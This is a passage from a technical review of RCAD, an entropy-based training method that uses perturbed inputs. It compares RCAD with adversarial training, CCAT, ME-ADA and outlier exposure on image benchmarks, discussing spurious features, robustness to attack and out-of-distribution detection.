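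The run succeeded because the step almost erases the core feature from x̃ and leaves much of the noise in place, which is the favourable case of the two-feature example. At the ERM solution estimated above, the core weight is 0.62 and a typical noise weight is 0.28, so the step changes the core feature more than a typical noise feature. With α = 0.7, it lowers the average core value from 0.5 to 0.07. This fits the more formal account by Setlur and colleagues, in which most altered examples land near the boundary along the core feature, but fits less well with the idea that adversarial directions consist mainly of spurious features.

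The same reasoning explains the failure at α = 0.01. With unlimited data, the entropy stand-in at this α would average 0.62 for a classifier that uses only the core feature and 0.52 for one that uses only a noise feature. At α = 0.7, the values are 0.82 and 0.46. With only 20 examples, some combination of noise features will happen to vary little in the sample and so give low scores everywhere. This can easily reverse the difference of 0.10 at α = 0.01, but is much less likely to reverse the difference of 0.36 at α = 0.7.

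The second artificial problem has a curved boundary. Setlur and colleagues drew 20,000 training points from two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, added 623 dimensions, and applied normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every dimension. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. ERM correctly classified 100% of the training points and 80.4% of new points. In a cross-section through the two useful dimensions, ERM's boundary separated the crescents poorly, while RCAD's boundary followed their shape.

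The comparison includes two methods that keep the original label on altered examples. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single small step to alter each example, while ME-ADA trains on altered examples chosen to raise both the loss and the entropy.

| Method | 625 dimensions, noise 0.10 | 625 dimensions, noise 0.75 | 1,000 dimensions, noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
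| RCAD | 94.9% | 89.6% | 87.1% |
| ME-ADA | 90.9% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| ERM | 80.4% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| FGSM training | 78.8% | 77.9% | 72.0% |

RCAD performed best in all three versions, which is the strongest direct evidence that it can suppress noise features in a non-linear network. Setlur and colleagues do not report how much these results varied across repeated runs. The comparison also omits label smoothing and a confidence penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on altering the inputs.

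### Accuracy on ordinary test images

For images, Setlur and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, for 200 passes through the data. They ran each method ten times and reported averages. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the SVHN house numbers, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of a large photograph collection) and two random subsets of CIFAR-100. The table combines their test accuracies, in per cent.

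| Training set | ERM | RCAD | RCAD with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 images | 76.4 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Adding RCAD to four existing recipes on each of the six datasets raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The recipes were standard data augmentation, label smoothing, mixup, and blanking out or replacing patches of an image. The gains were largest with little data, at about three points for label smoothing on the 2,000-image set.

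That pattern fits the theory, because noise features fade as the sample grows. But most methods that reduce overfitting also help more when data are scarce, so the pattern is not specific to RCAD. A comparison with label smoothing on CIFAR-100 subsets of different sizes is more informative.

| Training images | ERM | Label smoothing | RCAD | RCAD minus label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
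| 1,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 0.3 |

RCAD has a clear advantage on small subsets and almost none on the full dataset. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because Setlur and colleagues report RCAD's full-data accuracy as 77.7% in this comparison and 77.3% in the one above. The lower figure would put RCAD just behind label smoothing. Both figures have a margin of less than 0.1 points, so variation between runs does not explain the difference.

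Combining RCAD with label smoothing gives better evidence that the altered inputs matter. On the full CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone reached 77.4% accuracy and the combination reached 79.1%. Setlur and colleagues had chosen the amount of smoothing on held-out images, so lowering confidence further on the training images should not have helped much.

The benefit of the large step doesn't seem to depend on the entropy formula. Setlur and colleagues also applied label smoothing to x̃, which still gives the original label more weight than any other class. This did clearly worse than RCAD with a step of 0.02, but about as well with RCAD's own step of 0.5, and possibly better on a few benchmarks. The argument for maximising entropy was that nobody knows the right label for an image so heavily altered. If a target that still favours the original label works equally well, the large step is probably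 more important than training towards a completely uniform prediction.

With a larger network, the Wide ResNet 28-10, RCAD's gain over ERM was 2.1 points when training on 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, 0.4 on 10,000 and 0.2 on all 50,000. Setlur and colleagues also continued training an existing network on the full ImageNet dataset, where it reached 77.45% accuracy with ordinary training and 77.76% with RCAD. They call this result preliminary, partly because they had not tuned α and λ for the task.

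They also tested RCAD on regression, using five small datasets. The network predicts each number as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. RCAD improved the likelihood of the test data on four datasets and worsened it on the fifth, the wine dataset. These results provide little evidence about spurious features. The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log(2πe · variance), so the extra term directly raises only the predicted variance. The likelihood could improve because the network estimates uncertainty better, even if the predicted mean still depends on the same features.

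### How far the step goes

Setlur and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1.2 on the 2,000-image version of CIFAR-100. RCAD helped only when α was above about 0.5. They report that below this value, the altered image was indistinguishable from the original. The usual setting of 0.5 is therefore at the edge of the range that worked in this test, although the threshold may differ on the other datasets.

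The RCAD paper describes its step as ten times larger than in adversarial training, comparing 0.5 with 0.05. The two step sizes are not directly comparable. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every pixel value by the full step size. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so an FGSM step of 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √3072, or 2.8. RCAD's published formula multiplies the raw gradient, whose length varies from image to image, by α. With α = 0.5, the RCAD step is longer than the FGSM step only if the gradient's length exceeds 5.5.

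For a well-fitted example the gradient tends to be short. With two classes it equals

∇ₓ[−log p(y | x)] = −(1 − p) ∇ₓm

where p is the probability of the correct class and m is its lead in logits. At 99% confidence the factor 1 − p leaves only one hundredth of the slope of m. If m were linear in the input, x̃ would reach the boundary when α(1 − p)‖∇ₓm‖² equals m. The table applies this to α = 0.5.

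| Confidence on x | Logit gap m | Factor 1 − p | Slope ‖∇ₓm‖ needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 118 |

Once the model has fitted an example, x̃ stays close to x unless the network's output is very sensitive to its input. The entropy term then approximates the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, which applies to the unaltered image. The entropy term's gradient is also weak at such high confidence. This suggests that RCAD acts mainly early in training and on images the model has not yet fitted.

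The step-size test partly answers this objection. A plain confidence penalty does not depend on α, but RCAD's accuracy did, so the step must have moved at least some images far enough to affect accuracy. The altered images that Setlur and colleagues show also look very different from the originals. Image networks can have steep loss gradients, as their sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes shows.

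The analysis would change if an implementation rescaled the gradient before taking the step. If it rescaled every gradient to length 1, well-fitted images would move as far as any others, but a step of 0.5 would change a typical CIFAR pixel value by only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result would look like the original. If it used only the gradient's sign, a step of 0.4 would change every pixel by 40% of its range, and the result would be easy to distinguish from the original. The published descriptions fit best with the raw gradient and a network whose loss is steep enough to make some of the steps very large.

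The theorem uses the margin loss, under which every example that moves travels exactly α when the weights have length 1. With cross-entropy, the distance shrinks as the model improves, so the training that makes the core feature strong enough for the theorem to apply also shortens the steps that the theorem relies on.

### What happens to a shortcut

Noise weights shrink in the theory because noise features have the same average for both labels. A shortcut feature's average differs between the labels in the training population. Suppose one of the d extra features had mean β_s y instead of zero. The average update to its weight on moved examples would be roughly β_s − 2αw_s, which has the same form as the update for the core weight. Apart from differences in variance, nothing in the algorithm distinguishes a shortcut from the core feature. If β_s is larger than β, the updates favour the shortcut.

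RCAD itself uses cross-entropy, so we also check the two-feature example. The core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, and ERM gives them weights of 2.20 and 2.94. The calculation below, which is not from a published experiment, treats the features as continuous and applies one RCAD step with α = 0.5 to each kind of example with label +1. It lists how strongly the entropy term pushes on each weight at λ = 1, multiplied by the share of such examples, with x̃ held fixed while the weights change.

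| Features that match the label | Share | Core value in x̃ | Shortcut value in x̃ | Push on core weight | Push on shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| Only the core feature | 4.5% | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Only the shortcut | 9.5% | −1.35 | 0.53 | −0.029 | +0.011 |
| Neither | 0.5% | −2.09 | −2.46 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In total, the entropy term pushes the core weight down about three times as hard as the shortcut weight. Examples that both features classify correctly hardly move, and they push equally on the two weights. The difference comes from the examples that only the shortcut classifies correctly. On those examples, the step shrinks the shortcut feature from 1 to 0.53 and exaggerates the misleading core feature from −1 to −1.35. The core feature then makes the model about 81% confident in the wrong label, so maximising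 entropy reduces the weight on that feature.

Examples in which only the core feature predicts the correct label should have the opposite effect, and the step exaggerates the shortcut in them, from −1 to −2. But these examples are less common, and the step makes the model 99.5% confident in the wrong label, where the gradient of the entropy is almost zero. A uniform-target loss would push harder on the shortcut in these examples.

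At λ = 0.02, after the cross-entropy has adjusted, the core weight falls by about 3.6% and the shortcut weight by 2.2%. A plain confidence penalty would lower both by about 2%. The decisions stay the same because the shortcut already had the larger weight, but RCAD slightly increases the model's relative reliance on the shortcut. The conclusion is the same with α = 1, or if the derivative passes through the step as in the theorem.

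If the core feature were 95% reliable and the shortcut 90%, the results for the two features would be swapped, and the shortcut would lose more. In this example, RCAD thus favours the feature with the larger weight. It could help a model that already relies mainly on the core feature, but not one that relies mainly on a shortcut. A deep network with many features may not behave this way, and the benchmarks above cannot show whether it does, because their test sets contain the same shortcuts as their training sets.

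## Relation to adversarial robustness

Adversarial training trains a model to predict the original label on perturbed inputs close to x, while RCAD trains it to be uncertain on inputs farther away. RCAD may still make the model harder to attack, because many attacks follow the same loss gradient that RCAD uses to perturb inputs. This would not necessarily reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts, since a feature can be hard to attack and still be spurious.

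### Distances at which the two demands agree or conflict

Adversarial training minimises the worst cross-entropy inside a small ball around x:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(y | x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the input and ε is the radius of the ball, whose shape depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

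If x̃ lies outside the ball, a model can meet both requirements by staying confident inside the ball and becoming less confident beyond it. Confidence must fall more abruptly the nearer x̃ is to the ball. Suppose a two-class model should be 95% confident at a distance of 0.05 and 50% confident at 0.5 in the same direction. Its logit gap must fall from 2.94 to 0 over a distance of 0.45, an average slope of 6.5. If x̃ is 0.06 away instead, the average slope must be 294. A prediction that changes this quickly is sensitive to small alterations, which is what adversarial training tries to prevent.

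When x̃ lies inside the ball, the two losses can apply to the same prediction. With two classes and λ = 1, the sum −log p − H is lowest when the correct label's probability p is 0.78. Replacing the entropy term with the uniform-target loss gives 0.75. The two losses therefore favour different levels of confidence, but the correct label remains the most likely one. A network with limited capacity may not reach this compromise at every point in the ball.

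### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Adversarial training does not constrain predictions just outside the ball. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its error was 1.7% under attacks of that size but 100% under attacks of size 0.4. They suggest that requiring high confidence causes this failure, because a model can sensibly extend uncertainty, but not high confidence, to arbitrary inputs.

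Their method, CCAT, therefore lowers the target confidence inside the ball. It first searches for the change that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The target for the altered image is a mixture of the correct label, with weight a, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − a:

a = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target fall steeply. The table gives its values for ten classes.

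| Size of the change, as a share of ε | Weight a | Target probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

For CIFAR-10, where ε is 0.03, changing pixel values by just 1/255 of their range lowers the target to 0.32. CCAT therefore trains the model to be uncertain at distances where adversarial training would make it confident. Half of each training batch is unaltered images with their ordinary labels, which keeps the model confident on normal inputs.

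Stutz and colleagues give an example with two points exactly ε apart, one from each class. Each point is an allowed perturbation of the other, so adversarial training assigns both labels to both points, and the model learns to predict the more common class everywhere. CCAT's target at distance ε is uniform. If the points are equally common, the ideal prediction at each is therefore halfway between certainty and a uniform distribution, or 75% for the correct class, and the model classifies both unaltered points correctly. An attacker can still turn one point into the other, and no classifier could tell the altered point from the genuine one, so the example supports CCAT only on accuracy for normal inputs.

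CCAT resists attacks by rejecting inputs when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. On SVHN, the threshold was about 0.6. To compute the error under attack, they counted the test images for which an attacker could find an accepted input that the model misclassified, then divided by the number of images for which the attacker could find any accepted input. The networks with ordinary adversarial training could also reject inputs.

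The next table gives these errors in per cent. In training, both methods used only ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03 and an equal mix of altered and unaltered images.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without rejection | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
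| ℓ2, size 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, size 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Changes to the image border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT's advantage over adversarial training is clearest on attacks that neither method saw in training. Against the training attack, CCAT did better on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10, where TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5%, although with a much larger network. Training for low confidence near the training images therefore cannot fully replace training on the correct label there. The low confidence does extend well to meaningless inputs. When Stutz and colleagues altered random images to raise the model's confidence, CCAT rejected all of them on both datasets, while adversarial training accepted 86.3% on SVHN and 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

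How much these figures matter in practice also depends on how harmful a rejection is. A rejected image does not count as an error, but the user gets no answer. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could succeed by causing rejections.

### High-entropy examples with their original labels

ME-ADA, one of the methods that Setlur and colleagues compared with RCAD, also uses entropy and altered inputs, but in a different way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, alternate between two phases. In the first, they hold the weights fixed and change each input by gradient ascent to increase

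−log p(y | x̃) + β H(x̃) − γ ‖z(x̃) − z(x)‖²

where z is the network's internal representation just before the last layer. The first two terms favour inputs on which the model is wrong or unsure, and the third keeps the representation close to the original. In the second phase, they add the altered inputs to the training set with their original labels and train the weights on the cross-entropy.

Entropy therefore rises in the first phase and tends to fall in the second, as the model learns to assign the original label with confidence. RCAD would instead lower the model's confidence on the same altered image.

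Zhao and colleagues derive their entropy term from the information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep little information about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. They look for inputs that the current model cannot compress this way. Their bound uses the entropy of the predicted class over the whole dataset, which is high when the model predicts many different classes. The algorithm instead maximises the average entropy of single predictions, which can differ greatly. A model that predicts 50% for both classes on every input has the highest possible average entropy, but its predictions reveal nothing about the input. The derivation therefore loosely motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

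The experiments support the entropy term more directly, because removing it from ME-ADA gives an older method, adversarial data augmentation (ADA). After training on 10,000 MNIST digits, accuracy on SVHN was 32.0% with ERM, 35.7% with ADA and 42.0% with ME-ADA. On USPS, a set of digits similar to MNIST, adding the entropy term lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 79.1%. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments measure robustness to new domains and image corruptions, not to adversarial attacks.

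In related work, "robust" can also mean accurate on corrupted images. *EntProp* (Enomoto, 2024) selects the images in each batch for which the model's predictions have the highest entropy, alters them along the loss gradient and trains on them with their original labels. Its "robust accuracy" is accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, so a high value does not show that the model would withstand an adversarial attack.

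### RCAD under a one-step attack

Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD against a one-step FGSM attack with a strength of 0.05. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.5 → 24.7 | 76.4 → 67.4 | 95.2 → 88.3 |
| Adversarial training | 27.1 → 27.2 | 73.2 → 73.1 | 93.1 → 92.9 |
| ADA | 28.7 → 27.0 | 76.5 → 72.7 | 95.2 → 88.1 |
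| ME-ADA | 29.4 → 27.6 | 77.1 → 74.8 | 95.6 → 93.1 |
| RCAD | 30.4 → 28.1 | 77.3 → 74.5 | 95.7 → 93.0 |

The attack lowered ERM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.9 points and RCAD's by only 2.7. RCAD had the highest accuracy under attack on the small dataset and was within 0.3 points of ME-ADA on the other two. On CIFAR-10, RCAD led ERM by 0.5 points before the attack and 4.7 points after it, so better accuracy on unaltered images explains only a small part of its lead under attack.

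An undefended network kept 88.3% accuracy in Setlur and colleagues' test, which suggests that the attack was weak. Stutz and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an error of 100% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03, even though it could reject inputs. They used many attacks, most with far more than one step, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large. Adversarial training also lost almost no accuracy under attack in Setlur and colleagues' test, and on the small dataset its accuracy rose slightly.

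The size of the attack is also unclear. Setlur and colleagues give its strength in the ℓ1 norm, but FGSM normally has an ℓ∞ limit. Taken literally, their figure is a total change of 0.05, which would alter each value by less than 1/200 of a brightness step if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. They call the results preliminary and conclude only that RCAD "may be somewhat robust".

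### How low confidence can mislead an attack

An attack may fail because the model makes no errors near the image, or because the gradient does not lead to the errors that exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Lower confidence can cause it, but not merely by making the gradient shorter. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ₓ[−log p(y | x)] = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

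where the sum covers all the wrong classes. With two classes, there is only one term, so dividing both logits by two changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. FGSM, which ignores the length, would therefore produce the same altered image and the same prediction, and the model would be exactly as vulnerable as before.

With more classes, the gradient is a weighted sum of directions, one for each wrong class. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, its closest rival 0.09, and the other eight classes 0.01 in total. The rival's direction has 90% of the weight, so the attack moves the input towards the nearest boundary. Label smoothing trains the model towards equal probabilities for the nine wrong classes, which would give the rival only 11% of the weight and weaken the attack without moving the boundary. If the gradients of the ten logits were perpendicular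 and equally long, a Euclidean step of a given length would then reduce the correct class's lead over the rival by about 25% less than a step aimed directly at the rival.

Training for uniform predictions can also create flat regions. Where the logits stay equal across a region, the gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack that reaches such a region has no direction to follow, even if a confident error lies just beyond it. CCAT is designed to produce predictions that are almost flat near the edge of the ball.

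Stutz and colleagues' tests on SVHN indicate how much this can matter. They ran seven kinds of attack, several of them repeatedly from different starting points, for 84 runs in total. The table compares the error from the most successful runs with the error obtained by counting every input on which at least one run succeeded.

| Model | Best single run | Second-best run | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
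| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

The best single run found nearly all the known errors of the adversarially trained network, but only about 60% of CCAT's. CCAT's advantage is 28.5 points when measured by the best run alone, but 16.9 when all runs are combined. Attacks on CCAT also needed up to 1,000 steps, compared with 200 for adversarial training, and had to discard any step that didn't help. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack. It also means further attacks are more likely to find new errors in CCAT than in the adversarially trained network.

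AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, reduces both problems. One of its losses compares the correct logit with the largest wrong one, and one of its attacks uses no gradients. FGSM has neither safeguard. RCAD's smaller loss of accuracy could come from a thicker boundary or from a gradient at x that no longer points towards nearby errors. Because RCAD trains on the result of a single gradient step, a one-step attack such as FGSM is particularly poor at distinguishing between these explanations.

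### Whether robust models rely less on shortcuts

RCAD's rationale assumes that adversarial directions consist largely of spurious features. If that were generally true, a model that resists attacks should rely less on such features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that such a model can rely on them more. In the linear regression they analyse, the inputs are normally distributed and the output depends only on the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about the output once the core features are known, so ERM with unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight.

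An attacker who can change the input by at most ε can shift the prediction of a linear model with weights θ by at most ε‖θ‖_q. The value of q depends on the attacker's norm p through 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker always pushes the prediction away from the correct value, so the squared error becomes

(|Y − θ · X| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Averaging over the normal distribution gives the adversarial loss

0.36 σ² + (0.80 σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

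where σ² is the ordinary squared error. Adversarial training thus penalises the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size. For ℓ1 attacks it is the largest weight, for ℓ2 attacks the Euclidean length, and for ℓ∞ attacks the sum of the absolute weights.

A calculation shows why this can favour spurious features. Suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of the core feature, so the model can split the weight between them with little effect on its predictions. The table gives the largest shift an attacker can cause, in multiples of ε.

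| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the prediction from each feature | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The same, with the spurious feature three times as large | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a model that uses both features forces the attacker to split a limited budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight across features does not improve robustness. Using a spurious feature with a larger scale still helps, because it needs a smaller weight and the same perturbation changes it proportionally less.

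Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern when they computed the best weights for two core and three spurious features. The share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it did so only after they increased the scale of the spurious features. When they changed the relationship between core and spurious features, models that used both kinds of feature lost more accuracy than models that used only the core features.

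They also compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with ordinary networks of the same design. One test measured how much accuracy fell when objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. Accuracy fell more than in the ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training, it fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

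On Waterbirds, the gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the opposite background was larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and for six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The evidence for ℓ2 training is fairly consistent, although the ten networks share two designs and are not independent. Five or six networks out of ten is weak evidence about ℓ∞ training. The Waterbirds test retrained only the last layer, so it measures which features the networks had learnt from ImageNet, not the effect of adversarial training on Waterbirds.

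Lower overall accuracy could explain part of these gaps, because adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on altered datasets by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly the same for all networks on images with noise or blur, which affect object and background alike. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. These photographs also change the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

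A shortcut can make a model more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most images from the other five slightly green. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images. In this case, a network would score higher on an evaluation of adversarial robustness by using the shortcut.

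The effect of ℓ∞ attacks seems to depend on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study classification with normally distributed core and spurious features. To simplify the analysis, they train one classifier on ordinary data, use its gradient to perturb the training set once, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data with the original labels. They find that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, the benefit remains only if the core feature separates the classes more easily.

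Part of the reason is that an ℓ∞ change subtracts the same amount from every feature's average agreement with the label. As a rough illustration calculated for this report, suppose the features have equal variance and the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. A spurious feature of the same size that matches the label 75% of the time averages 0.5. A change of 0.2 removes 20% of the core average and 40% of the spurious one, so the core feature becomes relatively stronger. If the spurious feature is instead twice as large and matches the label 95% of the time, it averages 1.8 and the same change removes only 11%, so adversarial training favours the spurious feature.

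Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they recomputed the attack at every training step, but all their experiments used artificial data. Their findings agree with those of Moayeri and colleagues, since in both analyses ℓ∞ training favours spurious features that are large or easily separable.

For images, the kind of alteration may matter more than its size. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses changes that alter a classifier's decision but keep the image realistic. On Waterbirds, networks trained on such images had 12% higher worst-group accuracy than networks with standard training, and relied less on spurious correlations than networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations.

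## Performance on shifted and unfamiliar data

Training for high entropy on unfamiliar inputs teaches a classifier to flag them (OOD detection), but it need not help the classifier label shifted inputs correctly (OOD generalisation). For example, the background-only classifier for Waterbirds labels images with water "waterbird" and images with land "landbird". If further training made it give both classes 50% on any image with neither water nor land, such as a house number, it could flag all such images. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land would still be zero, because the training would not have changed how it uses land.

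A network that uses energy to detect unfamiliar inputs can learn to do so without changing its classifications. The energy of an input is −log Σ_k exp(z_k). Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so a network can mark an input as unfamiliar by lowering all its logits by the same amount. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal network trained to have high energy on outside data gives exactly the same class probabilities as an ideal ordinary classifier.

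### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the uniform-target loss to real data from outside the task. Here x̃ is an unrelated example, not an altered copy of x. In most of their image experiments, they fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs with λ = 0.5. The outliers for CIFAR and SVHN came from a collection of 80 million small web photographs, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR.

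The detector flagged an image as unfamiliar if the network's top class had a low probability. The table shows the false-alarm rate, which is the percentage of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar test images came from datasets that the networks had not seen as outliers during training.

| Training set | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
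|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 |

Exposure to natural photographs also made the house-number classifier better at flagging very different inputs, such as emojis and letters from street signs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep classification accuracy almost unchanged, so they tuned the method for detection alone. They did not test whether the networks became better at classifying shifted images of familiar objects.

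The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. They warn that a network trained on text may similarly learn easy cues that separate the outlier corpus from the training corpus. The same problem arose in the two-feature example, where a model with one extra input could recognise the perturbation and keep its shortcut. The failed noise experiment is evidence that this also happens in real networks.

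Using more varied outliers improved detection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of detection quality, was 78.5% with ten classes of CIFAR-100 images as outliers, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Images that a generative network was trained to produce near the decision boundary were less useful. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 32.3% without them, 37.3% with them and 11.8% after further training on real photographs.

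In Bitterwolf and colleagues' ideal solution for this loss, the top-class probability equals

1/K + p(in | x) [max_y p(y | x) − 1/K]

where p(in | x) is the probability that x came from the training distribution and not from the outliers. The score therefore mixes two kinds of doubt. With ten classes, an image that is 90% likely to be familiar but could equally well belong to two of them scores 0.46. An image that is only 50% likely to be familiar, but would certainly be a ship if it were, scores 0.55 and so looks more familiar than the first.

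If the test outliers resemble the training outliers, the best detection score is p(in | x) alone, the probability that an input is from the familiar distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outlier exposure with a network that uses shared layers to classify inputs and to predict whether they are familiar. The two methods detected outliers about equally well when trained in the same way. Better detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on flattening the class probabilities.

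### Unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut

A photograph of an empty lake is harder to detect as out-of-distribution than an image of house numbers, which contains neither birds nor water, if the classifier has learnt to associate water with waterbirds. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of birds appeared on their usual background. At 50%, the background carries no information about the label.

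They then measured how many unfamiliar images each network accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' measure reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted, using energy as the score. iSUN and LSUN are general collections of scenes.

| Birds on usual background | Land or water without birds | iSUN | LSUN | SVHN |
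|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 15.3 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 57.4 | 52.7 | 43.9 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger shortcut severely worsens detection. The evidence is good for iSUN, where the rise from the first row to the last is about four times its standard error. It is weaker for the empty landscapes, where results varied widely across the four runs and the rise of 14.5 points is less than twice its standard error. The networks also accepted 60% of these landscapes when there was no shortcut to learn, so much of the difficulty comes from the landscapes' resemblance to the training images.

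The networks' answers are clearer evidence that the networks relied on the background. On average, they classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Ming and colleagues found the same pattern with faces. They trained a network to recognise grey hair, using a dataset in which about 83% of grey-haired people were men. The network then classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

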